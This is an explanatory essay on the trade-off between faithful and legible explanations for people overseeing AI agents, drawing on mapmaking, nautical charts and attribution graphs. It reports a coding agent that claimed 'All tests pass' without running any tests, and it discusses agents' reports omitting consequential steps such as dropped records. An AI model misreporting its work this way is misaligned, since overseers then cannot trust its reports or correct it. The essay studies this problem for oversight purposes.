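# Trading faithfulness for legibility in explanations given to human overseers

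## What do faithfulness and legibility mean, and why do they conflict?

An explanation of an AI system is a readable account of how the system produced an output or carried out a task. The system does far more than anyone could read. A language model performs billions of calculations for each word it writes, and an agent, meaning a model that works through a task by itself with software tools, may take hundreds of steps. A readable explanation therefore omits some details, combines others and sometimes distorts them. How much of this is acceptable matters most to people who must act on the explanation. Mapmakers, who also have to shrink something large onto a page, have worked on a similar problem for much longer than computer scientists have.

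Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes to decide whether to approve an agent's 300-step analysis of a data set. Reading the full log would leave two seconds per step, so the reviewer reads the agent's one-page account instead. Around step 140, the agent dropped every record with a missing value, which may have been sensible but changed the population the results describe. If the account omits that step, the reviewer approves a conclusion about a different group of people than they had in mind. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives dropped records and a changed evaluation criterion as examples of choices that users need to check when they supervise an agent instead of making the decisions themselves.

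Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of what the agents had executed, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions by working developers. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and on average a report mentioned about one action in eleven. As they point out, a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so brevity is not a fault in itself. But one agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run a test.

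The reviewer is an overseer, meaning a person who must approve, correct, investigate or stop an AI system and who relies partly on explanations of it. A clinician deciding whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the cause of a wrong prediction are also overseers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that operate a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser midway, and the agent needs their approval before an irreversible action, but these controls don't help a user who hasn't noticed the problem.

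Overseers may receive several kinds of explanation. Feature-importance scores give each part of the input a number for how much it affected the output. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for computing these scores. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) applied SHAP to a classifier of European Court of Human Rights judgments. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A self-explanation, such as the agent's one-page report, is the model's own account of why it answered or acted as it did.

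Other methods start from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it turns words into before producing new ones. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that led to one output and of their effects on each other. Such tools produce complex output, so they "don't speak for themselves" (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, introduced a method that tries to translate activations into text. One module writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

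### Definitions

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the system's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping the two strictly apart, since an explanation can have either without the other. A separate text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing reasons, but nothing guarantees that those reasons are connected to what the model computed. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than one that looks wrong.

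Nobody can therefore grade faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. A person who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people do better at a task doesn't show that they are faithful either, as a thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. Imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the important words in a model's input, but instead highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. The tool would help an overseer accept or reject answers, but not find out what to repair in the model.

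Legibility has a less settled meaning. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check", and measures it by how accurately people with limited time can judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. A legible solution in this sense lets the reader verify the answer, even if the model reached it by a different route. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses legibility to mean whether a human can follow the reasoning in a trace. It scores this from 0 to 4, and confused, mistaken or uninformative reasoning can still get full marks if a reader can follow it. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the output, and distinguishes both from faithfulness.

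Their scores don't penalise length, so a clear trace of two hundred pages could get a 4 even though the reviewer with ten minutes would get nothing from it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and backtracking against a trace, partly because wordiness adds to a human reader's mental load. That is closer to what overseers need. For them, legibility is how easily and correctly the intended reader can understand an explanation in the time available, so a text that is legible to a specialist with a free afternoon may not be to a manager between meetings.

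### Testing for faithfulness

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because, as Emmons and colleagues note, nobody can yet perfectly interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Reports of an agent's actions are easier to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare each report with a log that the agent had not written, though a log records only what an agent did, not why. To test explanations of a model's reasoning, researchers mostly change the input and see whether the model behaves as the explanation would lead one to expect.

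Suppose an explanation lists a set of input features, R, as the ones that mattered. Let s be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability it assigns to "refuse the loan". Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when R is removed, s(everything) − s(everything except R), and a large fall is good. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only R is kept, s(everything) − s(R alone), and a small fall is good.

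The two can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, even though they sound like ways of measuring the same quantity. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a toy model that has four features and outputs a score of 20 when all four are present.

| Features the explanation names | Score with only these kept | Score with these removed |
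|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 |

The explanation that picks features 2 and 3 ranks first on sufficiency, because keeping only those features preserves the most score. The one that picks features 3 and 4 ranks first on comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the score most. Another measure compares the importance scores with the effect of removing features one at a time, which lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 for features 1 to 4. The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest does best on this measure, but it is the worst of the three on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

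Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement, which is not a measurement error, to the explanation. A bare list of features could mean that the output depended on those features or that they were enough to produce it. Someone has to choose between these meanings based on what the explanation is for. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a stray watermark wants to know what happens without the watermark. A clinician may instead want to know whether the listed symptoms would support the diagnosis by themselves. An overseer learns little from hearing that an explanation is faithful, or 90% faithful, without knowing which test was used.

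A different approach asks whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, illustrate it with a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age and the model gives them different answers, so a faithful explanation of either answer should mention age. To turn this into a number, an observer (in their experiments another language model) predicts the answer on the neighbouring case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

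(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 0.3. A negative score means that the explanation misled the observer. Mayne and colleagues took their neighbouring cases from real data sets, which avoids a known weakness of deletion tests, where an input with pieces missing may be unlike anything the model normally receives. They found some gain for all 18 models they tested. However, a perfectly faithful explanation that the observer could not follow would score zero, so a low score may reflect either poor legibility or poor faithfulness.

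### Where the aims collide

A neural network is a composition of functions, so one could explain any prediction by writing them all out. That explanation would be perfectly faithful but, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out, of no use to a human. Anything shorter is an approximation, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it will always differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask that faithfulness be judged by degree instead, so that an explanation can be faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs.

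The reader's limited attention forces the choice. If the reviewer had a free week, they could go through all 300 steps, and the one-page account would only be a convenience. But when they have ten minutes, each line about a routine file read leaves less time for the line about the dropped records. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues encountered this problem in their work on browser agents, where a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors is overwhelmingly long, while a summary of the overall process can hide errors in carrying it out.

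Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the conflict. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses explaining one decision instead of the whole model, though even one decision is often too complex to explain without approximation. Some of the metrics surveyed in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) measure one property while limiting the other, for instance by setting a minimum for faithfulness. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) recommends judging a method across the whole range from most readable to most complete, and cites a warning against using human ratings to choose a point in that range. People favour simpler descriptions, so a developer who follows their ratings may end up with a persuasive system instead of a transparent one.

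The conflict disappears when the missing detail is irrelevant to the overseer's decision. If the agent opened the same file four times and retried a download that had timed out, cutting those steps shortens the account without changing the reviewer's decision. The share of actions omitted is therefore a poor guide to quality, and the session data fit that view. Where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because later edits are only a rough sign of trouble. Better arrangement can also help without any loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues grouped the evidence from code and agent logs by behaviour and linked each item to its source, and in most settings AI monitors became better at spotting the consequential decisions. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in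 Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training a model for faithfulness also tended to make its reasoning easier to follow, as judged by an automated grader.

The difficulty is that someone has to know what is irrelevant before the overseer sees the account. That may be feasible for a routine approval, but any step might matter to an investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong. And when the agent writes its own report, the system under review chooses what to include.

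### The mapmaker's version

Cartographers accept this predicament as a normal part of their work. In *How to Lie with Maps*, a standard introduction to how maps distort, Monmonier writes that to be useful and truthful, "an accurate map must tell white lies". A road drawn to true scale would usually be too thin to see, so mapmakers draw it far too wide. A map that showed everything would bury the critical information in what Monmonier calls a "fog of detail". Mapmakers call the necessary trimming "map generalization" and have named operators for it, such as eliminate and merge.

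On this view, some distortion helps convey the truth. Most of the literature on faithfulness is less tolerant of distortion. Monmonier also warns that readers who accept white lies are easy to deceive with serious ones, because they trust the mapmaker to know where to stop. Overseers of AI systems are probably worse placed than map readers, because few of them can inspect the computation the way a hiker can compare a map with the hillside.

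Monmonier's main warning is that any map is "one of an indefinitely large number of maps" that could be made from the same data. A mapmaker can try different features and symbols and keep the version that suits their case, or that suits a bias they haven't noticed. Someone explaining a model has the same freedom. Shanklin and colleagues give an example from lending, where US law requires a creditor who refuses an applicant to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the model's risk score, but add nothing unless both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The notice has room for two reasons. One established method, based on Shapley values, splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each interacting factor, so the notice lists delinquency and inquiries. If the lender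 instead ranks each factor by how far the score would fall if the applicant corrected that factor alone, the notice lists credit history and credit use. Each notice is accurate by its own rule. But if the lender's file overstates how much credit the applicant is using, only the notice that lists credit use would prompt the applicant to check.

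## How do mapmakers decide what to drop, merge, move and enlarge?

Mapmakers could draw countless maps from the same data, but scale and purpose narrow the choice. Scale is the ratio of a length on the map to the matching length on the ground. One centimetre stands for 250 metres at 1:25,000 and for a kilometre at 1:100,000. Cartographers call 1:100,000 the smaller scale because objects appear smaller on the map.

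Shrinking a map on a photocopier would make it unreadable. Weibel and Dutton, in *Generalising spatial data and dealing with multiple representations*, describe a competition for space that arises because each square kilometre gets less paper, while symbols have to stay large enough to see and so cover more ground. A road line half a millimetre wide covers a strip 12.5 metres across at 1:25,000 and 50 metres across at 1:100,000. A house 15 metres from the middle of the road is therefore visible beside the line at 1:25,000 but hidden under it at 1:100,000. The mapmaker then has to move the house, drop it or join it to its neighbours.

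Weibel and Dutton describe one settlement at four map scales. At 1:1,000, each dwelling has a detailed outline. At 1:25,000, the dwellings are plain rectangles, and some are merged. At 1:100,000, they become tinted blocks between the streets, and at 1:250,000, a city is one tinted shape and a smaller town is a dot. A firefighter looking for a side entrance needs the outlines, while a driver crossing the country needs the dots. Weibel and Dutton consider purpose at least as important as scale, and point out that a map for cyclists should emphasise different roads from a map for drivers.

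### The operators

Cartographers have never agreed on names for the changes they make. In *A typology of operators for maintaining legible map designs at multiple scales*, Roth, Brewer and Stryker (2011) compared earlier lists of these changes, or operators. The lists had 17 operators between them, and only simplification appeared in every list. Their own typology has 24, of which four change the map's content, seven the geometry of its features, nine the symbols and four the labels. The ten in the table matter most for explanations, and each has a loose counterpart in the one-page account of an agent's 300-step analysis.

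| Operator | What changes | What stays | Counterpart in an agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Some features disappear | The remaining features, unaltered | Omitting routine file reads |
| Reclassify | Features get new or fewer classes: deciduous and coniferous woods become "forest" | Where the woods are | Calling timeouts and refused logins "errors" |
| Aggregate | Many features become one of higher dimension: a scatter of points becomes an area | The extent they cover together | Replacing forty edits with "cleaned the data" |
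| Collapse | A feature drops to a lower dimension: a town's area becomes a dot | Its location | Reducing an hour of debugging to "fixed a bug" |
| Merge | Several features become one of the same dimension: neighbouring buildings become a block | Their dimension and rough position | Reporting four reads of a file as one |
| Displace | A feature moves away from a neighbour | Relations such as which side of the road it is on, as far as possible | Telling related steps together, out of order |
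| Exaggerate | Part of a feature grows: a hairpin bend gets wider | The characteristic shape, which would otherwise vanish | Spending a paragraph on one step out of 300 |
| Simplify | A line loses points | Its overall character | Giving only the turning points of a long search |
| Smooth | Small wiggles go, and points may move or multiply | The line's general course | Leaving out false starts |
| Typify | Fewer, new symbols replace a large group | The pattern of the group | Describing a "typical" query that the agent never ran |

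Eliminate and typify both reduce the number of items shown, but only eliminate leaves items that a reader can look up. Typify might turn a street of twenty houses into seven evenly spaced squares. The reader can rightly conclude that houses line the street, but there may be no house where the third square stands. Similarly, if an agent's account lists three of its forty database queries, the reviewer can find those three in the log, whereas a "typical" query composed for the summary has no entry there.

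Roth and colleagues distinguish merging from aggregating by dimension. Merging keeps the dimension the same, turning areas into a larger area or lines into a single line, so two buildings become one and the alley between them disappears. Aggregating changes the dimension, producing a new kind of object that stands for the whole group. Old labels may then no longer fit, so Roth and colleagues advise removing a label when the features beneath it have changed meaning. A label can also fit the group but hide its most important member. For example, "cleaned the data" accurately describes forty edits but leaves out what the reviewer needed to know, that one of them dropped every record with a missing value.

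When mapmakers displace or exaggerate a feature, they knowingly draw it in the wrong place or at the wrong size. They displace objects to preserve the relations between them at the expense of exact position, so a house moved away from a widened road should stay on the same side of it. Exaggeration adds emphasis, and Roth and colleagues note that its purpose is not to preserve those relations. They treat enlarging a whole symbol as a separate operator, adjust size, because it doesn't change the underlying geometry.

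Most of the symbol operators are gentler than this. They change colour, pattern or transparency, or add a mark such as a bridge where one road crosses another. In *Mastering Map Scale*, Brewer and Buttenfield report a class exercise testing how far such changes could go. Seven graduate students used three databases to make maps at scales from 1:10,000 to 1:5,000,000, limiting themselves to restyling symbols and removing kinds of feature. One student drew state roads as a wide red-and-white dashed line down to 1:38,000, a thinner version down to 1:50,000 and a single black line beyond that. The class covered almost the whole range this way, though they had to remove the rivers and lakes at 1:300,000 because no database suited that scale. The test was lenient, since the students judged the results by eye and left out place names. Still, it suggests trying a better presentation before altering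 the content, as Sun and colleagues did when they regrouped the evidence from agents' logs.

### How far to go

The name of an operator leaves open how to carry it out. "Simplify this line" is an operator, and Roth and colleagues list at least seven algorithms for it. One of the best known is the Douglas-Peucker algorithm of 1973, which works as follows:

1. Draw a straight line between the two ends.
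2. Find the point that lies furthest from it.
3. If that distance is within a chosen tolerance, drop all the points in between. Otherwise keep the furthest point, split the line there and repeat on both halves.

Take a line through the points (0,0), (1,0.2), (2,1.5), (3,0.1) and (4,0), with a tolerance of 0.6. The straight line from (0,0) to (4,0) runs along the horizontal axis, so the three middle points lie 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1 away from it. The peak at (2,1.5) exceeds the tolerance and stays. On the left half, the new straight line runs from (0,0) to (2,1.5) and has length 2.5. The distance of (1,0.2) from it is

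|1.5 × 1 − 2 × 0.2| / 2.5 = 0.44

which is within the tolerance, so that point goes. On the right half, (3,0.1) lies 0.52 from the line between (2,1.5) and (4,0), and it goes too. Three points remain, and the largest error is 0.52.

A tolerance of 0.5 would have kept (3,0.1) as well, and a tolerance of 1.6 would have flattened the line completely. A cruder algorithm for the same operator, which keeps every third point and the end, would leave (0,0), (3,0.1) and (4,0) and lose the peak, the line's most noticeable feature. Readers similarly learn little from the label "simplified" on an explanation unless they also know the method and how much error it allowed. The Douglas-Peucker tolerance at least limits how far any dropped point can lie from the new line, while an ordinary written summary has no comparable limit on its error.

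Even so, a small error in distance can mislead readers about something important. *Scale and Generalization* (Raposo, 2017) gives the example of a city on a river bank. Simplifying the river may send it through the city, and the mapmaker then has to move the city back to the correct shore. Without that correction, the map could misplace the city relative to the river even if every point on the river was within tolerance.

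For the number of objects to keep, cartographers have a rule of thumb that Töpfer and Pillewizer published in 1966, known as the radical law because it uses a square root:

n_f = n_a × √(M_a / M_f)

Here n_a is the number of objects on the source map and n_f the number on the new one, while M_a and M_f are the numbers after the colon in their scales. A map with 200 objects at 1:25,000 keeps 200 × √(25,000 / 100,000) = 100 of them at 1:100,000. Each side of the sheet shrinks to a quarter of its length, so half the objects have to fit into a sixteenth of the area, which makes the new map eight times as crowded. Keeping the old density would leave only 12 or 13 objects. The law therefore keeps many more objects than fit comfortably, and mapmakers have to make room with smaller symbols, merging and the other operators. Brewer et al. (2012) used the law to match the thinning of roads to suitable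 scales on United States topographic maps.

The radical law determines how many objects to keep but not which ones. *Scaling of Geographic Space as a Universal Rule for Map Generalization* (2013) proposes keeping the large ones and eliminating or aggregating the rest, because many kinds of geographic feature include a few large objects and a great many small ones. That is sensible for a general map, but size can be a poor guide to importance. Kastrisios, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sailing the Rough Seas of Automated Electronic Navigational Charts Compilation*, describe software for nautical charts that keeps every isolated island, however small, and enlarges those too small to see, because a lone island matters to ships. Islands of the same size close to a larger coast may become points or part of the mainland. Similarly, the step that dropped the incomplete records might be one line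 of code among thousands, but everything after it depended on it.

### Changing the data or only the drawing

Mapmakers can simplify the database behind a map or only the picture drawn from it. They call work on the database "model generalization", where "model" means a digital model of the landscape. Mackaness and Chaudhry define it as selecting, simplifying and aggregating the stored features. Work on the picture is "cartographic generalization", which Foerster and Stoter describe as producing a readable map that respects cartographic constraints.

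Weibel and Dutton place displacement only on the drawing side. A house needs to move because the road symbol has become too wide, and in the database, where roads have no symbols, there is no collision to resolve. Reclassifying and collapsing are typical changes to the data, while displacing, enhancing and typifying belong to the drawing, and merging can happen in either place. (Roth and colleagues reverse the two lists in one sentence of their review, but their next paragraph has them the right way round.)

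Changing a map's data affects everything people later compute from it. Raposo shows that simplifying the outline of Tennessee changes the state's calculated area. Moving a house on the drawn map doesn't affect later calculations as long as the database keeps its true position. Overseers have a similar reason to check whether an explanation leaves the underlying record intact. A reviewer can recover a step missing from an agent's summary if the full log still exists, but not if the software discarded those entries to save space.

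### Readable or true to the original

*Point, Line, and Area Generalization* calls map generalization "a contradictory process" because the changes that make a map easier to read can also remove detail and alter positions and relations. Early software used rules that paired a situation with an action. One such rule, from Catalonia's mapping agency, moved buildings apart if they were separated by 7.5 to 10 metres and merged them if they were closer. These rules become unmanageable when many situations overlap. In 1991 Beard proposed describing the desired map and letting the software look for changes that produce it. Harrie, in *Weight-Setting and Quality Assessment in Simultaneous Graphic Generalisation*, distinguishes constraints, which state the result to obtain, from rules, which state what to do.

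Constraints fall into two groups. A legibility constraint requires the map to be readable, for example by setting a minimum symbol size or spacing. A preservation constraint requires the map to keep some property of the original, such as which roads connect. Burghardt, Schmid and Stoter (2007), in *Investigations on Cartographic Constraint Formalisation*, observe that a map that has been reduced to a smaller scale but not yet simplified meets all its preservation constraints but violates many of its legibility constraints. Most repairs then make the map more legible but preserve less of the original.

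They also point out that the two are checked differently. Anyone with the finished map and a ruler can find symbols that are too small or too close together, but checking whether the map has kept the right connections, shapes and patterns also requires the source data. This is probably the most useful idea overseers can take from mapmaking. A reader can see that an explanation is confusing and ask for a clearer one, but an explanation that has lost something important may look fine. If all the feedback comes from readers who never see the source, it will push explanations towards legibility, and nobody will notice what has been lost.

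Even professionals find preservation harder to specify. Burghardt and colleagues compared the constraints that the mapping agencies of Catalonia, France and the Netherlands wrote for a software test. Minimum sizes and the removal of features made up 72% of the Catalan constraints, 39% of the French and 92% of the Dutch, and the Dutch agency wrote none about shape, pattern or distribution. A minimum width can be given as a number, but one of the shape constraints required only that "target shape should be similar to initial shape". The agencies wrote these lists for small test areas, so the percentages may not hold for their maps in general. But human cartographers had been using their own judgement to fill gaps in the constraints, whereas software can follow only the written ones.

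Since the constraints conflict, someone has to decide how much of each to give up. Harrie's method asks the mapmaker to set an allowed violation for every type of constraint, such as 8 metres for moving a building and 1 metre for standing too close to a road. Software then looks for the map with the smallest total penalty, where each constraint adds

(actual violation / allowed violation)²

Suppose that a building would have to move 6.5 metres to be far enough from a road, and that no other constraint affects it. If it moves m metres, the penalty is (m/8)² + (6.5 − m)², which is smallest at m = 6.4, so the building ends up 0.1 metres too close to the road. If the two allowances were swapped, it would move only 0.1 metres.

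Harrie expected this formula to leave conflicting constraints violated by the same fraction of their allowances. In this example the fractions are 0.8 and 0.1, so the stricter constraint gets more protection than Harrie intended.

Harrie also tried a statistical method that derives the weights from the data. It gave low weights to the constraints that the first attempt had violated most, including those for keeping objects apart, and the resulting map was hardly simplified. How often a constraint is violated doesn't measure how much it matters, so someone who knows what the map is for has to decide that.

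In a larger trial, Harrie reduced a Swedish map from 1:10,000 to about 1:50,000. Of around 4,000 constraints, 121 exceeded their allowance, 22 of them by more than a factor of two and two by more than a factor of three. The software put a red mark wherever a violation passed a chosen threshold, for an editor to look at. One building had grown and moved away from one stretch of road, and ended up too close to another stretch of the same road. The software did not flag this because it had no constraint between the building and that second stretch. An automatic check on an explanation would have the same weakness, since it can only catch losses that someone thought to list.

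### Charts that err towards shallow water

Makers of nautical charts rank their constraints. Dyer, Kastrisios and De Floriani (2022), in *Label-based generalization of bathymetry data for hydrographic sounding selection*, put safety first, so the chart must not make the water look deeper at any location than the survey found it. Readable depth figures and their exact positions come next, and the general shape of the seabed comes last. *Generalization of Soundings across Scales* describes safety as a hard constraint, which the mapmaker may never break for the sake of something else.

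Chartmakers commonly choose which soundings, or measured depths, to print by sorting them from shallow to deep. They keep the shallowest, delete all deeper ones within a set distance, then repeat this with the next shallowest one left. If three neighbouring soundings are 4, 7 and 9 metres, the chart shows 4. The average, 6.7, would represent the area better, but a ship that needs 6 metres of water could rely on it and run aground. Dyer and colleagues improved the method by replacing the fixed distance with the space each printed number takes up, since "9.9" and "10" have different widths and heights. On four test data sets, their version did better on safety and legibility than methods based on a fixed distance or a grid.

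Chartmakers apply the same bias to depth contours, the lines that join points of equal depth. When they straighten a wiggly 10-metre contour, they move it only towards deeper water. Some water deeper than 10 metres then falls on the shallow side of the line, but no shallower water falls on the deep side.

Cartographers also check that a chart is safe between its printed depths. In the standard test, they take a triangle of printed depths and confirm that no sounding inside it is shallower than the shallowest corner. Kastrisios and colleagues warn that a sounding can pass this test and still be far from the depth a reader would expect. For example, if the corners are 5, 20 and 20 metres, an unprinted sounding of 6 metres right beside one of the 20s passes because it is deeper than 5, but a mariner there would expect nearly 20 metres of water. *On the Effective Validation of Charted Soundings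 and Depth Curves* therefore bases the safety constraint on the depth a mariner would estimate from the surrounding printed ones.

That standard would be demanding for AI explanations. A reviewer who reads that the agent loaded the data and then fitted a statistical model will assume that nothing important happened in between. If the agent dropped the incomplete records between those two steps, the account would fail the mariner's test even though both statements were true. Applying the test would therefore mean checking what readers infer from an account as well as whether each sentence is accurate.

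Too much caution also causes problems. Kastrisios and colleagues note that if a chart makes water look shallower than it is, a ship's electronic chart system sounds pointless alarms, and crews learn to ignore them. Some methods of smoothing the seabed can even make a usable narrow channel look like dry land. Their software caps how far a contour may move, which limits this bias.

Chartmakers can always err in the same direction because they know which error sinks ships. An explanation for a reviewer approving an analysis might do the equivalent by mentioning every step that could have changed the result, including some that probably didn't. The safe direction is less obvious when someone must decide whether to shut down a system that a hospital is using, because stopping it over a false alarm could harm patients, and so could leaving a real fault in place.

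### Where the comparison is weak

In *Reasoning cartographic knowledge in deep learning-based map generalization with explainable AI*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used explanation methods to study a neural network that simplifies buildings on maps. They found that the network relied more on the edges of buildings than on their interiors, and recommended scoring such networks on how well the edges match. The reverse, applying a mapmaker's operators to explanations of AI systems, is harder because much of what mapmakers rely on has no clear equivalent.

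A mapmaker works from a survey, which is selective, as Weibel and Dutton stress, because whoever builds a geographic database decides what to record. But the survey exists separately from the map, and if it looks wrong, someone can measure again. A log can play this role for an agent's actions, but there is no agreed equivalent record of the reasoning inside a model, so researchers have trouble stating a preservation constraint for that reasoning, let alone checking one.

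When a model explains itself, it is both the mapmaker and the thing being mapped. Redrawing a chart doesn't change the coast, but a developer who trains a model to write clearer explanations changes the model too. The model may also have been trained to please its readers, which would bias its choice of what to omit in a way that survey error would not.

Many operators also depend on distance. Mapmakers merge buildings that stand close together and move symbols that overlap. Steps in a computation can be close in time, in their location in the network, or in their effect on the answer, and each measure would group different steps. Anyone merging nearby steps has to choose a measure first, and that choice may shape the explanation more than the merging does.

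Finally, an explanation has no single scale. The radical law works because 1:100,000 means the same thing across the whole map. An agent's account may cover a hundred steps in one sentence and the next step in a paragraph, and that unevenness can be what the reader needs. The share of actions that a report mentions isn't an equivalent scale, because it doesn't determine how much detail any particular action gets. Such an account is more like London's Tube map, which Raposo mentions as an example of simplifying for clarity, than like a topographic map. The Tube map's distances are unreliable, but passengers can trust the order of the stations and the places where lines meet. An agent's account could be reliable in a similar way if it kept the decisions in order and showed which results depended on them, however unevenly it covered the steps in between.

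## What is lost when a model's computation is drawn as a readable graph?

An attribution graph mainly shows which parts of a model's computation feed into which others. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for drawing one. In its running example, a small 18-layer language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The finished diagram reduces a far larger computation to a handful of labelled boxes and arrows, which show "Digital" contributing the D, "Analytics" the A and "Group" the G.

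### From the model to the diagram

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A block of artificial neurons, called an MLP, then processes the information at each token. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to read one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, should each respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". Training minimises

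reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The first term is a preservation constraint, since the features have to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. The second is a legibility constraint, since nobody can follow thousands of active features at once. The weight λ balances the two, and the researchers chose it partly by which settings gave graphs they could interpret. Their largest substitute for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

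Typify is the closest mapmaking operator, because the features are new symbols that stand for patterns in the original activity. A reader may not find the "digital" feature among the model's own neurons. With the substitute in place of its MLPs, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

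To match the original model more closely, they correct the substitute for each prompt by adding back the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction at every layer and token. If one number in the real output is 10 and the features supply 8.5, an error node supplies the other 1.5. The corrected version matches the model's output exactly on that prompt, but only because these differences are added back. An error node represents computation that the method could not interpret. It has no inputs, so a reader cannot trace a path back past it, but the graph does show where the uninterpreted computation enters.

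They also freeze attention. While producing "DAG", the model works out how much information to take from each earlier token. The method copies those amounts from the original run and treats them as fixed, along with some scaling factors. The remaining effects then simply add up. The direct effect of one feature on another is

activation of the source feature × weight of the connection

and a feature's total input is the sum of the effects on it. The cost is a whole kind of content, which the method eliminates much as Brewer and Buttenfield's students removed the rivers and lakes from their maps. The graph accounts for the information that moved from "Digital" to the acronym, but not for why the model took it from there. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting attention, which the graph can't show.

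Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The software first rescales the inputs to each node so that their sizes add up to 1. Suppose that 80% of the input to "DAG" comes from a "say D_" feature, which promotes acronyms starting with D, and that 80% of that feature's input comes from a "Digital" feature. Along this path, "Digital" has an influence of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on the output. If A is the matrix of all these shares and I is the identity matrix, the influence of every node on every other node, added up over paths of all lengths, is

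B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the software keeps only the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one connection in 500, and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

Pruning is a clear case of elimination, and a reader can look up the missing nodes if someone has kept the full graph. But the software ranks nodes only by their influence on one output. Suppose an overseer wanted to know whether the model had recognised that the National Digital Analytics Group is fictional. A feature that represented this might barely affect the next three letters, in which case pruning would remove a feature the overseer needed to see.

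A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes. For example, three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers combine the three into one supernode. This is the merge operator, and as with maps, what counts as similar depends on the purpose. In a graph about digital technology, the differences between the three might be worth keeping.

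Merging also hides differences in how well the features fit the label. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues included it because it played a relevant role on that prompt. A reader who sees only the box would have no reason to suspect that it contains this feature.

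### What the scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to estimate how much of the computation a graph captures. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a reader can trace all the way back to the prompt without starting from an error node:

replacement = sum of B(output, e) over all prompt tokens e

The completeness score gives partial credit. It asks how much of each node's input comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error nodes, and gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

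completeness = Σ influence(t) × (1 − error share(t)) / Σ influence(t)

Here t runs over every node that receives input, the output has influence 1, and the error share is the fraction of a node's input that comes from error nodes.

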